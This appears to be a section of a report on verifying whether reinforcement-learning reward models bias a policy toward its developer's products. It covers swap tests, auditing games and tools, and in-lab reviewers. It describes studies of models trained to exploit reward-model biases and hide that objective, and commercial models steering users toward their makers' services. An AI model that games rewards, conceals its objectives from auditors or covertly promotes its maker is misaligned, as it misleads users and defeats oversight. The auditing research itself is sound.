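The auditor writes its pairs before the run, when nobody knows how the policy will write after hundreds of updates. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to answers that say a product will work with what the user already has, and none of the auditor's pairs mention this. By update 400 the policy has learned to write "Alder connects to your existing accounts in one click", and training has reinforced the phrase in thousands of answers. The earlier result is still correct for the auditor's pairs, but the policy no longer writes anything like them.

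The verifier should therefore repeat the audit on logged episodes from late in the run. The reward model scores 150,000 episodes, or 300 per update, so the last 100 updates contain 30,000. If 2% of those concern something the developer sells, the verifier has 600 episodes from 75 questions. Attempts at the same question are not independent, but even if all 600 episodes were, the smallest bias they could reveal would be about 0.011. To get more text from late in training, the verifier can ask the final policy 1,000 new questions about products and swap the names in its answers.

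If the bias is 0.002 on the auditor's own texts and 0.03 on texts the policy wrote late in training, the reward model has a preference that the original test missed and training exposed. The verifier should score each episode with the version of the reward model in use when the policy wrote it.

### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

The swap test can only check for a bias that someone has already thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find new ones. Its method took 50 pairs of answers scored by one open reward model, generated possible explanations for the scores, and kept those that held up when the answers changed. This left six candidate biases, including preferences for redundant detail, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning on data made from such findings reduced the biases in three reward models and mostly preserved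 their general ability.

A sample of 50 pairs is enough to find common biases but may miss rare ones. If a bias affects 2% of pairs, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is affected (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). For the example run, the verifier could draw the pairs from questions about products, where a relevant bias would be more common.

A grader's prompt can affect its preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favoured whichever identity the researchers assigned them, even a false one. If graders behave the same way, a prompt that begins "You are the developer's assistant" could bias a grader's scores in the developer's favour. The verifier should also test the grader with the exact prompt template in the manifest, and then again without any line that assigns it an identity.

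Hidden tests can favour particular products too. If the tests for a coding task only work with the developer's storage service, a correct solution that uses a rival's service gets no reward. Reviewers can check for this by running reference solutions written for several services.

### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could work out a model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) explains that the researchers gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they rate recipes more highly for including chocolate, even where it is completely inappropriate. The researchers trained the model to exploit these supposed preferences and then to hide that it was doing so. Its objective became pleasing reward models, even at the user's expense.

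Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, according to Anthropic's own 2025 account of the experiment. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Having the model write the user's next message also helped, because it had learned to hide the objective only in its own replies. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

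This is encouraging for auditors with good access, but with only one unsuccessful team, we can't tell how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck. The task was also easier in one respect than auditing the example run, because the training data included documents describing the false preferences, which a team could find by searching. A biased reward model would leave only ordinary-looking answers with slightly different scores.

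In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale by training 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and having an AI agent investigate them. The agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied passages of text for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the target model's internals helped less.

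The agent reliably found self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models did it openly. But models trained on examples of a behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents about it. A policy trained with a biased reward learns its bias only from examples, so that bias may also be harder to audit, especially if the policy promotes Alder only to certain customers.

*Diff Mining* introduces a newer method that compares a model's next-token predictions before and after fine-tuning. On the model from the 2025 experiment, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language from one of the false beliefs) and "AI". A verifier with the starting and final weights of the example run could check whether the developer's product names stand out in the same way.

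### Testing the policy for favouritism

The released policy can also be tested directly, and there is already evidence of favouritism in commercial models. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models preferred certain providers' services when writing code, and sometimes replaced the services in a user's existing code with those of a preferred provider. Catal and colleagues then tested whether models favour their own makers by giving 13 models 20 kinds of programming task in which several companies' services would work equally well.

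Six of the ten models with a commercial affiliation chose their own company's services significantly more often than the independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models built whole projects as agents, the gap reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, once the agent had chosen an affiliated service for its first file, 90.3% of later, unrelated files also used affiliated services.

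These results can't show whether the preference came from pretraining data, reinforcement learning or something else. In the example run, the verifier can give the same tasks to the starting and final policies. If the share of solutions using the developer's services rises from 30% to 45%, something in the run probably caused the increase, and the episode log can help identify it. The tasks should include long agentic projects, since a short question about databases might miss most of the effect.

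### Reviewers inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having third-party evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. The best argument for such reviewers is that they can change their questions as they learn more. An attested audit runs a test that someone chose beforehand and returns a number. A reviewer who notices that answers from late in training keep mentioning easy connections can look for the comparisons that led the reward model to score such mentions highly, read the instructions given to the raters, and ask who wrote those instructions.

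Emails, meeting notes and conversations with staff might also show reviewers how the developer chose its reward model, which no measurement in the reward path records. For example, the developer might have trained ten reward models and picked the one that sold the most databases in a trial. It might have compared reward weights on unregistered machines, or added a bonus after a request from its sales department. The chosen reward model could still pass the swap test.

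Auditing experiments also support giving reviewers more than chat access to the model. The three successful teams in the 2025 experiment had the training data, and the best tool in the AuditBench study needs a model that will continue raw text, which a commercial API may not allow. But access alone isn't enough. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to use tools that had produced the right evidence, or couldn't separate that evidence from noise. Human reviewers may do better, but a small team reviewing 150 reward programs and a million episodes will have the same difficulty.

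A reviewer's conclusion is also harder to check than a signed test result, because others have to rely on the reviewer's reputation instead of verifying a signature and examining the code. Reviewers who spend months in a company may come to share its assumptions, and they depend on its staff to show them the right documents. Confidentiality agreements can keep them from publishing their reasons.

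The two methods work better together. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the reward model favours claims about easy connections. She can write 800 new pairs to test this and have the attested environment run the reward model from the log on them. The regulator can then check the result without seeing her notes or the weights. Attestation also protects the reviewer, because the developer could otherwise give her a cleaner reward model than the one it used. Before she starts, she should compare the hash of the model she receives with the hash in the signed scores.
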